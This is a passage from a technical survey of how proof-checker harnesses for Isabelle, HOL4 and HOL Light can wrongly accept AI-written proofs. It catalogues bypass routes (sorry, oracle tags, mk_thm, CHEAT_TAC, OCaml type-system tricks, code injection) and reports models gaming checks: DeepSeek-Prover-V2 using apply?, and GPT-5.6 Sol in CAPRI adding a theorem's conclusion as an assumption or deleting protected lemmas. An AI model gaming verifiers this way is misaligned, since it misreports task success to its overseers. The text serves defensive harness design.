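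These theorems are almost certainly true, but they carry an oracle tag, so a strict harness would reject them. The published scores don't separate them from proofs that the kernel checked entirely. Liu and colleagues published the proofs they found, so anyone could list the oracles behind each one.

A final batch build would take little extra computation. Draft, Sketch, and Prove made up to 100 attempts at each of 488 problems and solved 200 of them when it started from human-written informal proofs. Rebuilding one accepted proof per solved problem would take 200 builds, after as many as 48,800 attempts. The build would also wait for Isabelle to finish any proofs it had queued to run in parallel.

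### Time limits and old scores

Draft, Sketch, and Prove was supposed to give Sledgehammer up to 120 seconds per call. Liu and colleagues found in PISA's source code that the actual limit was about 35 seconds, apparently because of a programming error. The code also called the solver cvc5, although the paper listed its predecessor, CVC4. Liu and colleagues corrected the limit and went back to CVC4, because Isabelle2022 didn't include cvc5.

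The short limit could only cause false rejections. A proof that Sledgehammer would have found in the 36th second counted as a failure, so the early scores were probably too low, though it is hard to tell by how much. Draft, Sketch, and Prove originally solved 39.3% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of school competition problems. Liu and colleagues reran the same method and solved 49.2% with the same number of attempts, but they also changed the language model, the prompts and other parts of the set-up.

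Liu and colleagues warn that reproducing their results requires the same type of processor. Even on the same machine, Sledgehammer and some proof methods don't always give the same result twice. They therefore used Isabelle to recheck the proofs they had found. Some reconstructed proofs failed because `smt` or `metis` timed out, which in their view doesn't mean that the theorems are unproved.

That is fair as a statement about mathematics, but it is too generous for counting successes unless Isabelle itself had accepted the proof at least once. Liu and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

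Time limits also make the systems hard to compare. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, reran LEGO-Prover and Draft, Sketch, and Prove with the same Isabelle release and post-processing. They had to raise LEGO-Prover's time limit to the 120 seconds intended for the other system. With the cheapest model they tested, LEGO-Prover solved 25.8% of miniF2F's test problems and Draft, Sketch, and Prove solved 35.9%, the reverse of the published order. LEGO-Prover did better with stronger models, but each of its attempts used about 6 to 14 times as much computing. When both systems used the same amount of computing, most of this advantage disappeared.

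The published scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do with Isabelle, because most of the systems used language models that are several generations old. On miniF2F, the best Isabelle result rose from 39.3% in 2022 to 50.0% for LEGO-Prover and 61.9% for ProofAug. On the PISA benchmark, it rose from 57% for Thor to 71% for a version of Thor with better lemma selection, and then to 79.2% for MiniLang.

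Errors in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. Liu and colleagues found miniF2F statements with wrong numbers or variable names, which made them impossible to prove validly. Other statements used natural numbers where the problem needed integers. Isabelle rounds negative results up to zero when it subtracts natural numbers, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a statement about subtraction can be true only because of this rounding. With a corrected benchmark and some further attempts, ProofAug's score rose to 66.0%. A system that solves nearly every problem in the uncorrected version should therefore arouse suspicion.

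### Sketches with gaps

Several Isabelle systems deliberately leave gaps in proofs. The model writes the main claims, and ordinary automation tries to prove each one. Jiang and colleagues mark the gaps with a special symbol, and ProofAug marks them with `sorry`. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes POETRY, which first finds an outline that Isabelle accepts with gaps, then treats each gap as a smaller theorem that may need its own outline. POETRY's longest proof in the PISA benchmark had 26 steps, compared with 10 for a similar system that worked strictly step by step.

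The danger is that an outline can pass even if one of its claims is false. Suppose the model had miscalculated in the earlier example:

```
proof -
  have "x^2 = 6" sorry
  then show ?thesis using assms by simp
qed
```

PISA runs this to the end and sets `finish` to true. The last step works because x = 3 and x² = 6 contradict each other. If the harness counted outlines, it would count this as a success.

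ProofAug next tries to fill the gap by running its standard methods and Sledgehammer on x² = 6, but they fail because the claim doesn't follow. It then replaces the block around the gap, which here is the whole proof, with a single `sorry`. The gap is now the original theorem, which the automation can prove in one line. If the automation had failed here too, ProofAug would have returned no proof.

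The result is a genuine proof that uses nothing the model wrote, so an experimenter learns little about the model from it. Jiang and colleagues found the same thing when they read 50 informal proofs that had led to successful formal ones. In 21 of them, the informal argument was wrong or merely restated the conclusion. In 13 of those 21, the automated prover had found its own proof, mostly without using the argument. Rewarding the model in such cases during training would reinforce wrong or empty arguments, even though no false theorem was accepted.

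An optional module of ProofAug calls the model when the automation can't fill a gap. It accepts the model's answer if it leaves Isabelle in the same state as `sorry` would, with the same goals, mode, facts and flags. This is a sensible way to check that the answer closes the gap and changes nothing else, but the algorithm as Liu and colleagues print it would also accept `sorry` itself, which produces that state by definition. Their program may well exclude this case, and they checked the final proofs again. The module accounts for only 1.6 percentage points of the results, about four problems. Anyone who reuses the printed algorithm to train a model should add a test that rejects `sorry` before an answer is accepted.

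The harness should count a sketch as a proof only after replacing every gap with a proof, running the assembled text from the beginning, and checking that the theorem does not have the tag for `sorry`. Checking the tag is better than searching the text for `sorry`, because the harness has written `sorry` into many intermediate versions and could easily save the wrong one.

### Searching with Isabelle and training on its verdict

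A false acceptance does lasting harm only if researchers train a model on the accepted proof. "Draft, Sketch, and Prove" and ProofAug use existing language models without training them further. If Isabelle or the harness wrongly accepts a proof, the score rises by one problem, but the model doesn't become more likely to produce similar proofs.

The seL4 and MiniLang experiments train their models on proofs written by people. He et al. replayed existing seL4 proofs and recorded 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step a person took next. Xu et al. used fixed rules to translate about 285,000 proofs from the Archive of Formal Proofs into MiniLang, and discarded the translations that Isabelle rejected. Isabelle's verdicts therefore determined which translations were kept for training, but they didn't change the translation rules, so the rules couldn't shift towards whatever Isabelle accepts.

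LEGO-Prover is an intermediate case because it never trains its model but saves lemmas that Isabelle has accepted and shows them to the model in later attempts. Its library grew to more than 22,000 lemmas. A false lemma could spread this way, but the model copies a lemma into its new file together with the proof, so Isabelle checks the proof again and the harness searches it again for `sorry`. The model also rarely uses the library, which further limits the damage. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined 189 successful proofs by one model and found 13 in which it had copied a lemma word for word. It never copied the same lemma into the solutions of two different problems.

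The clearest example of using Isabelle's proof checks as a training signal is a version of Thor, which searches for proofs one step at a time with help from Sledgehammer. According to Jiang and colleagues, expert iteration raised its score on the miniF2F test problems from 29.9% to 35.2%. This training could have taught the model to exploit a loophole in the harness, but the modest improvement gives no sign that it did.

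More systems may soon join this group. He et al. suggest that their system could produce new training data from its successful searches, and Liu et al. mention expert iteration and online learning as future work for ProofAug. In both cases, a success condition that was adequate for measuring a model would then be used to train it. The researchers should improve the check before they make that change, because afterwards they can no longer tell from the model's scores whether the old check was good enough.

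### No documented Isabelle exploit

Nobody seems to have documented a model that learned to exploit a loophole in Isabelle, whether through kernel bugs, oracle tricks, changed settings or even just writing `sorry` because a harness rewarded it.

The absence of reported exploits is only weak evidence that Isabelle harnesses are safe, because few researchers have run the kind of training that would produce one. Xu and colleagues surveyed 58 recent papers on machine-learning provers and found that only eight used Isabelle. Most of the systems in the table above never train on their own accepted proofs. An exploit could also have gone unnoticed, since few of the published rules include a check that would reveal it.

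The results themselves offer slightly better evidence. The system from He and colleagues solves 77.6% of the seL4 theorems overall, but only about 20% of those whose human proofs are longer than 10 lines. We would expect this gap from real proving, but not from a trick that worked on every theorem, which would do as well on hard theorems as on easy ones. The gap doesn't rule out a trick that works on a few theorems.

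DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a different prover, Lean, and a different kind of training, reinforcement learning that rewarded proofs Lean accepted. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a proof attempt could call the library-search command `apply?`, fail to prove the goal, and still compile without the error that should have reported the missing proof. The harness counted these attempts as successes. The smaller version of the model used `apply?` this way on several benchmark problems, including some that the larger version couldn't solve.

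This required a fault that hid the missing proof, a harness that relied on the absence of errors, and training that rewarded the result. Isabelle had a comparable fault in Isabelle2025-1, when batch builds accepted `sorry`, and PISA always accepts `sorry`. Harnesses that rely on two flags or an empty list of goals are also easy to find. However, most published Isabelle systems have not used training that rewards such results. Sledgehammer is also less likely than `apply?` to cause this problem, because it only prints a suggestion and leaves the goal open.

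Experimenters who do start such training could mix some false statements into the problems. The counterexample finders Nitpick and QuickCheck make these easy to find. He and colleagues' model proposed 8,445 steps while proving a theorem about the overflow of signed numbers, and the counterexample finders ruled out about half of the distinct states that these steps produced. Each state ruled out contains a goal that has no valid proof. If the harness ever counts one of these states as proved, the experimenter knows something is wrong without reading the proof, and can stop before the model trains on it.

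## Language models that pass the check by changing the theory

A model can pass an Isabelle build without doing the task it was given, even if nobody has trained it to do so. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to repair broken Isabelle proofs. Isabelle accepted the final version in 144 of 180 runs, but in six of those 144 the model had changed parts of the theory it was not allowed to change.

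Isabelle correctly accepted all six, because each file was a valid theory. Searching for `sorry` or listing the oracles doesn't detect this kind of change, because a theorem with an extra assumption is still a theorem, and a deleted lemma is no longer in the file.

### Twelve broken proofs

The tasks came from four Isabelle projects that Woodcock and colleagues maintain. One of them, SLEEC, formalises social, legal and ethical rules for autonomous systems. Six of the twelve proofs had failed during a project's history, and a person had repaired them. The experimenters made the other six by removing a proof from a theory that used to build. They checked beforehand that every task had a solution that changed only the proof, and hid that solution from the model.

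They compared five workflows and ran each one three times on every task:

| What the model could edit | Attempts | Isabelle's first error message | Valid repairs | Accepted but not permitted | No accepted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole theory | 1 | withheld | 22 of 36 | 0 | 14 |
| whole theory | 1 | shown | 24 of 36 | 0 | 12 |
| whole theory | up to 4 | shown | 31 of 36 | 3 | 2 |
| whole theory | up to 4 | withheld at first | 32 of 36 | 3 | 1 |
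| proof only | up to 4 | shown | 29 of 36 | 0 | 7 |

After a failed attempt, the model received the new error message and could try again. Retrying mostly made it more reliable on proofs it could already repair some of the time. With one attempt, it repaired the proof in ten of the twelve tasks at least once, and with four attempts and the whole theory to edit, it repaired eleven.

Each run ended as soon as Isabelle accepted a file, whether or not the changes were permitted, so the violations were visible. If the experimenters had made the model continue until it found a permitted repair, some of these runs might have ended as ordinary successes.

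### A theorem that assumes itself

In one of the six cases, the model had to prove that a relation between two specifications survives a change of names. It added the conclusion of the theorem to the theorem's assumptions. The same change is easier to see in an invented lemma, which states that reversing a list of numbers doesn't change its sum:

```
lemma rev_keeps_sum:
  fixes xs :: "nat list"
  shows "sum_list (rev xs) = sum_list xs"
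(* BEGIN PROOF *)
  by (rule refl)
(* END PROOF *)
```

This proof fails because `refl` only proves equations whose two sides are the same expression. An honest repair replaces the line between the two comments, for example with a proof by induction. The model's kind of repair looks like this:

```
lemma rev_keeps_sum:
  fixes xs :: "nat list"
  assumes "sum_list (rev xs) = sum_list xs"
  shows "sum_list (rev xs) = sum_list xs"
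(* BEGIN PROOF *)
  by (rule assms)
(* END PROOF *)
```

The name `assms` refers to the lemma's assumptions, so the proof only returns what the lemma assumes. The result has the form "A implies A", which the kernel can prove in two steps for any A, true or false.

After this change, a later proof that cites `rev_keeps_sum` must itself establish the equation, and will probably fail. The trick therefore works best on a theorem that nothing else in the project uses, which is often true of benchmark targets.

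In the other five cases, the model deleted protected text around the proof. Isabelle builds whatever remains, so it reports no error for a deleted lemma unless something else depends on it. Some projects include lemmas only to test that their definitions behave as intended, and deleting one removes that test.

Woodcock and colleagues classified the runs by whether protected text had changed, not by whether the model had proved the target. A model could write a valid proof but carelessly delete a neighbouring lemma along with the old proof. So only the case with the added assumption is clearly a false acceptance, though a developer would have good reason to reject all six files.

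### The edit contract

For each task, the experimenters wrote a contract, a short file that a program can read. It names the theorem to prove, the region that the model may edit, the commands it may not use, and the Isabelle version and session for the build. If R is the original project, R′ the edited one and C the contract, the rule for accepting a repair is

Accept(R, R′, C) = Build(R′) and Conforms(R, R′, C).

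`Build` is true if Isabelle builds the edited project successfully. It depends only on R′, so it can't reveal that a lemma has disappeared. `Conforms` compares the two versions, and is true if they meet three conditions:

1. Every protected byte is the same in both. This covers all the text outside the editable region and every file that the contract doesn't open for editing. The checker also rejects new or missing files.
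2. The edited project still declares the target theorem by name.
3. The edited project contains none of the forbidden commands. The checker removes comments and quoted text before it looks for them.

The altered version of `rev_keeps_sum` builds, still has the right name and uses no forbidden command. It fails the first condition because the new `assumes` line is above the editable region. The rule also rejects harmless changes, such as an extra space in a protected line, but Woodcock and colleagues prefer an exact boundary to judging which changes are minor.

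They tested the checker on a repair in which they had deliberately replaced the target proposition with `True`. Isabelle accepted the repair, but the checker rejected it. The checker also rejected all six of the model's violations. Nobody has formally verified the checker, so its users have to trust it as well as Isabelle and the contract.

The separate Check file from the Proving for Fun contest would also have caught the added assumption, because it restates the goal. It would have missed a deleted lemma unless it also cited that lemma. The contract catches both changes, but it needs an original to compare with, so it suits repairs better than new theories.

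The contract also has gaps that matter more in training than they did in this experiment. The sample contract forbids `sorry`, `oops`, `axiomatization` and `oracle`. A proof that uses `eval`, or that runs ML code through the `tactic` method, would still conform because these are proof methods, not commands. The three conditions also don't require the editable region to contain only a proof, so a model could finish the proof and then declare new notation, which might change how Isabelle reads the protected text further down. Woodcock and colleagues describe the search for forbidden commands as an additional safeguard. Making the contract safe against a model that looks for ways around it would require a longer list, or a parser that accepts a single proof and nothing after it.

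### Cheating where the model couldn't succeed

All six violations came from two tasks in one project, Temporal UTP. The per-task and per-workflow results together show that at least four of the six came from a single theorem about renaming, which no workflow repaired properly.

The two workflows that allowed four attempts at the whole theory ran six times on this theorem and produced no valid repairs. Isabelle accepted the final file in four or five of the six runs, but every accepted file had broken the contract. An experimenter who counted successful builds would have wrongly concluded that the model could usually solve the hardest task in the set.

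This also casts doubt on the idea that the deletions were accidental. At least three of the five happened on the renaming theorem. If the model had found good proofs of that theorem and deleted neighbouring text by accident, we would expect at least one of the 15 runs on it to contain a good proof without a deletion, but none did. The deletions probably helped the file to build.

That doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. A person repairing a proof may also add an assumption, because some theorems are false without one, although people don't usually add the conclusion itself. A model that has seen three error messages in a row may just make whatever change removes the error. The single-attempt workflows produced no accepted violations, but in two of those runs the model changed protected text without having seen an error message, and the file still failed to build.

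The experiment didn't train the model, so it can't show whether training would make a model do this more often. Across the two workflows with violations, Isabelle accepted 69 final files, six of which (8.7%) broke the contract. But expert iteration that relied on the build alone would have kept all 69 as training examples, including those six. In the Countdown-Code experiment, a much smaller share of bad examples was enough for one model to end up cheating.

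The percentages may not apply to other projects. The experiment used only twelve tasks, all from the experimenters' own work, and three runs on the same task are not independent evidence. All the main results come from one model. Woodcock and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a general rate of violations.

### Sending the model only the proof

In the last workflow in the table, the model received only the proof and the error message, and could return only a new proof. A program inserted that proof into the original file and checked the contract before starting Isabelle. The model produced 29 valid repairs and no violations. When it could edit the whole theory, under otherwise similar conditions, it produced 31 valid repairs and three violations.

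The difference of two repairs came from one SLEEC task, which the model repaired in two of three runs with the whole theory and in none with the proof alone. On the other eleven tasks, the two workflows had the same number of valid repairs.

The limit on editing probably didn't cause even this difference. A repair counted as valid only if it changed nothing outside the proof, so every valid repair in one workflow would also have been possible in the other. If the difference isn't due to chance, a more likely cause is that the model wasn't given the rest of the theory, so it lacked information about which lemmas it could use. An experimenter could give the model the whole theory and still accept only a proof.

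A later test suggests the same conclusion. Woodcock and colleagues kept the proof-only workflow and gave GPT-5.6 Sol two examples of successful repairs, one from a similar task. It produced 33 valid repairs out of 36, more than any workflow in the main experiment. But they also accessed the model through a different provider, and the improvement from 29 to 33 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.0625). A second model, Luna, produced 18 valid repairs out of 36 without examples and 21 with examples from Sol.

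The narrow interface took 64 requests and about 544,000 tokens, compared with 57 requests and 479,000 tokens for the whole theory. That is a small increase given that the narrow interface rules out changes to the statement. Some repairs need a new lemma or a different definition, and for those Woodcock and colleagues recommend that the developer explicitly widen both the contract and the interface.

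### Agents that write the statements too

An edit contract works because a person has already written the theorem. In autoformalisation, a model translates mathematics from ordinary prose into a prover's language, so it writes the definitions and the theorem as well as the proof. The checker then has no protected text to compare these with, and a person has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original.

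The models in this work are agents, which run for hours and call other programs as needed. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to a model. Isabelle/Q, which Paulson credits to Becker and Mulligan, is an add-on for Isabelle's editor that uses MCP. It lets an agent change a theory, look up lemmas, call Sledgehammer and read the current goals. PIDE MCP, by Kevin Kappelmann, similarly gives agents the live view that people get in the editor.

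The live view helps an agent find a proof, but it has the editor's weaknesses, so the finished theory still needs a batch build.

In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) used Isabelle/Q to have Claude Opus 4.6 formalise an algorithm that Isabelle uses to choose which type annotations to print. Isabelle leaves most types out of a printed formula so that people can read it. If it leaves out too many, the formula no longer means the same when Isabelle reads it back. For example, two constants that must have the same type may come back with unrelated types. The algorithm is supposed to keep enough annotations to recover the original formula (completeness) and no unnecessary ones (minimality).

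Because of a fault in this algorithm, Isabelle2025-2 sometimes dropped a necessary annotation. This didn't affect any proof, but two different statements could look the same when printed. A harness that compares statements should therefore use Isabelle's internal versions rather than the printed text, as the contest's Check file in effect does.

The original description of the algorithm contained no precise statement of either property and no proofs. A person and an AI agent separately wrote statements and proofs on paper, and a second agent then translated them into Isabelle. Kappelmann and colleagues wrote none of the Isabelle code themselves.

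### Proofs without `sorry` that proved too little

In both cases, the agent's first complete version had no `sorry`, so a harness would probably have counted it as a success. But human reviewers found that some of the theorems were not yet the right ones.

Starting from the AI's paper, the agent had proved completeness and minimality only inside a locale. A locale is a named part of a theory with its own assumptions, and authors use it to prove something once for everything that satisfies them. This invented locale is about any function that puts lists in order:

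```
locale sorting =
  fixes srt :: "nat list ⇒ nat list"
  assumes in_order: "sorted (srt xs)"
begin

lemma twice_in_order: "sorted (srt (srt xs))"
  by (rule in_order)

end
```

The lemma is correct, but it applies to a particular sorting program only once somebody proves that the program satisfies `in_order`. The agent had left out that proof, so its two main theorems didn't yet apply to the algorithm's output.

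The other translation had a related problem, which Kappelmann and colleagues call small but severe. The agent had put assumptions about one of the algorithm's tests into a locale before it defined the test. It could therefore have applied those assumptions to something else and derived a contradiction, though it didn't.

An assumption in a locale can stand in for a missing proof, like the added assumption in CAPRI, but it is harder to notice because it may be hundreds of lines above the theorem. The theorem has no tag because the assumption is neither an axiom nor an oracle. But outside the locale, the theorem includes the assumption as a condition, so a Check file that states the goal without that condition will reject the theorem.

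The reviewers found further mismatches in the version based on the AI's paper. The definition of when a formula is consistent with its annotations didn't seem to match the paper, although some of the team thought the paper was ambiguous. After the first round of corrections, the completeness theorem described the set of annotations the algorithm chose, whereas the paper's version described the formula the algorithm printed. The agent corrected this in the next round. The agent had also claimed to cover any order of processing the annotations but had fixed one order. This mistake remained in the final version, although the reviewers pointed it out repeatedly.

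The agent was also a poor judge of its paper drafts. It reviewed them itself and then simulated journal reviewers. These reviews found some real errors, including missing definitions and a misused assumption, but the agent soon declared the paper ready to publish. A human reviewer found that the wording of the minimality statement in the first draft allowed a choice that made the statement trivially true. A formal proof of that statement would have passed every check of the proof.

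### How much people still read

Since Isabelle checked the proofs, the reviewers could concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements. The two translations came to 1,938 and 2,071 lines and cost about $140 each in model usage. The translation of the AI's paper took more rounds of review, partly because the human author's paper was more formal and easier to compare with its translation.

The AI's paper took $70, two hours of computing and a day of human review, while the person needed about five days to write the other one. The saving is large, but a day of review is a lot for one result if a training run produces thousands.

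In a third experiment, Kappelmann and colleagues asked the agent to base its proof on an existing Isabelle library about greedy algorithms. The agent succeeded, but it copied definitions and lemmas from the library when it should have imported them. A reader can rely on an imported definition that other people have already used and examined, but must check a copy again because the agent may have changed it.

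Dmitriy Traytel, one of Kappelmann's co-authors, left an agent alone for much longer. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude, using PIDE MCP, worked almost without a break for three weeks and finished an Isabelle proof of more than 100,000 lines. The theorem is the main result of *Relative arbitrage problem under eigenvalue lower bounds* (Lai, Shkolnikov and Soner, 2025), a mathematical finance paper. A relative arbitrage is a portfolio that beats the market.

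Claude Fable 5 wrote as much as its usage limits allowed, and Claude Opus 5 then continued from Fable's notes and plans. Traytel mostly told the agent to formalise the paper and keep going, and occasionally suggested looking in the Archive of Formal Proofs before formalising a new concept. He wanted a project he wouldn't be tempted to check every hour, and chose one in a field where he calls himself "quite clueless".

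This is strong evidence that an agent can complete a long Isabelle proof, but much weaker evidence that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper, because someone who doesn't know the field can't easily tell whether a definition is slightly wrong. Traytel says he is in no position to discuss the mathematics, though Mykhaylo Shkolnikov and his co-authors on the finance paper can. Shkolnikov is Traytel's second cousin, and Traytel prepared the proof as a surprise for him.

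Of the 100,000 lines, a reviewer would only have to read the final statement, the definitions it uses directly or indirectly, and any assumptions from locales. The reviewer can skip the proofs if the batch build and the oracle checks succeed. There is less to read when more of the definitions come from established libraries, so the suggestion to look in the Archive first is useful for checking as well as for speed.

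The chance of catching a wrong definition also depends on what is being formalised. Paulson reports that Josef Urban used ChatGPT or Claude to formalise a large part of a standard topology textbook, at first in 130,000 lines for the prover Megalodon. If the formalisation defines a basic concept wrongly, some well-known theorem later in the book will probably be impossible to prove. With a single new research result, there may be no later theorem to expose the mistake, so the agent can finish the proof without anyone noticing.

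## HOL4 and HOL Light as training environments

In Isabelle, a harness can reject every submission that contains ML code and still accept most proofs. This doesn't work in HOL4 or HOL Light, where the proofs themselves are ML code. HOL's guidebook describes HOL4 as "just a library for theorem proving in Standard ML", and a user who types 3 + 4 at its prompt gets 7. HOL Light works the same way in OCaml. This is the earlier lemma about adding an empty list to the end of a list, in HOL Light:

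```
let APPEND_NOTHING = prove
 (`!xs:A list. APPEND xs [] = xs`,
  LIST_INDUCT_TAC THEN ASM_REWRITE_TAC[APPEND]);;
```

The function `prove` takes a statement and a tactic and returns a theorem. The text after the comma is an OCaml expression whose value is a tactic that uses induction, as the Isabelle proof did. But OCaml has to evaluate the expression first, and evaluating an expression can also print text or write to a file.

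HOL4 and HOL Light have simpler kernels than Isabelle. They lack promises for parallel proofs and overloaded definitions, which led to circular proofs and circular definitions in Isabelle. HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml, according to *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019).

### Tags in HOL4

HOL4's counterpart to `sorry` is the tactic `cheat`. According to its reference page, it closes any goal, never fails, and attaches the tag "cheat" to the resulting theorem. As in Isabelle, every theorem derived from that one inherits the tag. The function `mk_thm` turns any statement into a theorem and attaches the tag `MK_THM`. `mk_oracle_thm` does the same but lets the caller choose the name of the tag.

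The function `tag` reads these records. In an example from HOL's *tag*, a theorem made with `mk_thm` has one list containing `MK_THM` and a second, empty list that seems to be for axioms.

A harness needs a list of permitted tags, because rejecting every tagged theorem could reject genuine proofs. *Basic Definitions*, a set of course slides by Tuerk, Buiras and colleagues, lists the common tags. `DISK_THM` only means that HOL4 saved a theorem to disk and read it back, and a genuine proof can inherit this tag from the library. Other tags mark results from outside solvers, and "fast proof" marks proofs that HOL4 skipped to build a theory quickly.

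A list of permitted oracle tags works only if the model can't run its own ML code, because a program that calls `mk_oracle_thm` can give an unproved statement the tag of a permitted solver. HOL's *Structure FinalThm*, a listing of kernel functions, also includes `disk_thm`, which produces a theorem from stored statements and tags without taking a proof as input. The library files therefore need the same protection as the harness.

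HOL4's build tool, Holmake, can also accept a failed proof. According to the FAQ on HOL's website, by default it turns a failed proof into a theorem with `mk_thm` so that it can check more of the file. The theorem gets an oracle tag, but a harness that only checked whether the build finished could reward any wrong proof. The flag `--qof` ("quit on failure") prevents this. The FAQ is undated and the default may have changed, so experimenters can test their own version with a deliberately broken proof.

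### Axioms in HOL Light

HOL Light records unproved claims for the whole session. Its function `mk_thm` turns any claim into a theorem by adding it as an axiom, and HOL Light's *mk_thm.doc* (2012) marks it "dangerous!". The function `axioms()` lists everything that `mk_thm` or `new_axiom` has added, including goals closed with the placeholder tactic `CHEAT_TAC`.

This list doesn't show which theorems depend on which axioms. If a HOL4 file contains nine good theorems and one gap, the tags show which theorems to reject, but in HOL Light one extra axiom casts doubt on everything proved later in the session. The list does include openly declared axioms, which Isabelle's `thm_oracles` misses.

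HOL Light also has a function, `mk_fthm`, that adds no axiom. According to *mk_fthm.doc* (2012), it returns a theorem with any conclusion the user wants and a special assumption that is equivalent to "false". This is sound, and a harness can catch it by requiring the finished theorem to have no assumptions.

OCaml itself provides routes that leave no such trace. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) names "object magic", a mechanism that defeats OCaml's type system, and mutable strings, which let a program edit a theorem after HOL Light has proved it. Newer versions of OCaml make strings immutable by default, but object magic still exists.

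| Route | Trace |
|---|---|
| Isabelle: `sorry` | oracle tag on the theorem |
| Isabelle: `axiomatization` | no oracle tag |
| HOL4: `cheat`, `mk_thm` | oracle tag on the theorem |
| HOL4: `mk_oracle_thm` | oracle tag, with a name the caller chooses |
| HOL4: proof skipped in a fast build | "fast proof" tag on the theorem |
| HOL Light: `mk_thm`, `new_axiom`, `CHEAT_TAC` | entry in the session's list of axioms |
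| HOL Light: `mk_fthm` | false assumption on the theorem |
| HOL Light: defeating OCaml's type system | none in the list of axioms |

### What TacticZero could earn without a proof

The early machine-learning systems for HOL4 and HOL Light avoided most of these routes because their models didn't write code. *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to train a prover for HOL4 from theorem statements, without human proofs. At each step the prover chose one of nine tactics, which didn't include `cheat`, and filled in any arguments from a list of earlier theorems or the variables in the goal.

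TacticZero keeps several sets of goals, and proving every goal in any one set would prove the theorem. At each step, the model picks a set and applies a tactic to its first goal. If the tactic changes anything, the program adds a new set in which the resulting subgoals replace that goal. The old set remains, so the model can go back to it. The theorem is proved once any set is empty.

Proofs found by trial and error are rare, so Wu and colleagues also rewarded signs of progress:

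| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| proves a theorem that it has proved more often than average | 5 |
| proves any other theorem | 15 |
| runs out of its 50 steps | −5 |
| a step produces new subgoals | 0.1 |
| a step solves a subgoal | 0.2 |
| any other step | −0.1 |

Suppose an agent produces new subgoals for all 50 steps and proves nothing. It earns 50 × 0.1 = 5, loses 5 for failing, and ends with 0. But the training also discounts rewards by 1% per step, which shrinks the final penalty more than the early gains. If the last step gets both its progress reward and the penalty, the total is

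0.1 · (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹) − 5 · 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 3.95 − 3.06 = 0.89.

An agent whose 50 steps all have no effect gets about −7.0, although it has proved just as little. If the first agent could alternate between producing a subgoal and solving one, it would get about 2.9.

The same rewards can encourage the agent to delay a proof. If it can finish now for a reward of R but first takes a step that produces an irrelevant subgoal, it gets 0.1 + 0.99R, which is more than R whenever R is below 10. The agent therefore gains by delaying on theorems worth 5 but not on those worth 15. It can still finish after the extra step because the set of goals it was about to finish remains available.

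Wu and colleagues recognized the general problem and explained that the penalty for failure makes an agent less likely to pursue "irrelevant progress". They added that an agent that keeps applying the same tactic to the same goal will eventually change nothing and lose 0.1 per step. Fifty productive steps are therefore a best case for an agent that proves nothing. The trained model found its proofs in 11.7 steps on average, so it wasn't routinely delaying them until the step limit. It proved 132 of 268 test theorems, compared with 112 for three outside provers combined.

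HOL4's kernel ensures that a model earns the rewards of 5 and 15 only with a valid proof, provided the program builds the final theorem from the tactics' justifications. It can't do the same for the rewards of 0.1 and 0.2, because a tactic can correctly reduce a goal to subgoals that are harder than the goal or even false, and the kernel doesn't check those subgoals until someone submits a proof of them.

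### DeepHOL and the order of theorems

DeepHOL, a HOL Light prover from Google Research, learned only from complete proofs. Its training loop added each round's successful proofs to the training data. This is close to expert iteration, so it would have reinforced any invalid proof that the checker accepted. Bansal and colleagues report no such proofs, and the model had little to exploit because it could only choose among 41 standard tactics.

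Making the search fast enough required changes to HOL Light. Loading all the libraries took up to 20 minutes, too long to repeat on each of thousands of workers. The modified version loads a small core in seconds and registers the remaining theorems through its programming interface without rerunning their proofs, so those theorems are effectively assumed to be true.

The modified HOL Light also doesn't keep track of the proof. DeepHOL sends it a goal, a tactic and arguments, gets back a list of subgoals, and assembles them into a proof outside the prover. A bug in this assembly could lose a subgoal and make an incomplete proof look finished. Bansal and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that turns a finished proof into OCaml code and loads it into HOL Light, where every step has to pass through the kernel. With this check, as with Sledgehammer, the search doesn't need to be trustworthy.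 Their description of the training loop doesn't mention the checker, so anyone reusing the design should make sure proofs pass it before a model trains on them.

Replay alone doesn't stop the model from citing the theorem it is supposed to prove. The benchmark contains 29,462 theorems and lemmas that people had already proved, and the model chooses its arguments from these. If it could cite the target theorem, it would finish in one step, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. Citing a later theorem can also lead to circular reasoning. Suppose the model proves A from B and, on another attempt, B from A. Both proofs replay in a HOL Light session that has loaded the human proofs, but together they prove neither A nor B.

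Bansal and colleagues prevent circular proofs by putting all the theorems in one list, in the order people proved them. A proof may cite only theorems earlier in the list than the one it proves, so no theorem can depend on itself. Isabelle's numbered promises follow the same principle.

DeepHOL also removes unnecessary citations before training. It reruns each step without one of the cited theorems, and if the result is the same, it drops that theorem and uses it as an example of what not to cite. The model therefore gets no credit for listing dozens of theorems on the chance that one will help.

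The best version of the training loop proved 38.9% of 3,225 validation theorems, compared with 32.65% for the best model that only imitated human proofs. *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues, 2019) later reported 56.3% without human proofs, using a newer model and a search for related theorems. All the training data in that experiment came from proofs that the system itself had accepted.

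### Language models that write HOL Light proofs

A language model writes the tactic expression itself, so it can write `CHEAT_TAC` or any other OCaml code. *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with explicit checks for this. Its 2,284 problems come from a cryptographic library that Amazon Web Services uses, and people had already proved all of them in HOL Light. Many require a proof that a particular sequence of ARM or x86 machine instructions always produces the right result.

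The benchmark supplies the statement, and the model returns only a tactic expression. An OCaml parser first confirms that the submission is a single valid expression. Without this check, a submission could close the call to `prove` early and add other commands, which Rao and colleagues compare to SQL injection. The benchmark then checks the expression's type and runs the proof with a time limit.

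It also compares the output of `axioms()` before and after the proof, and returns the verdict CHEATING if the two differ. It can't require an empty list, because the benchmark itself replaces the proofs of earlier theorems with `CHEAT_TAC`, so the list is already long when the model's proof starts.

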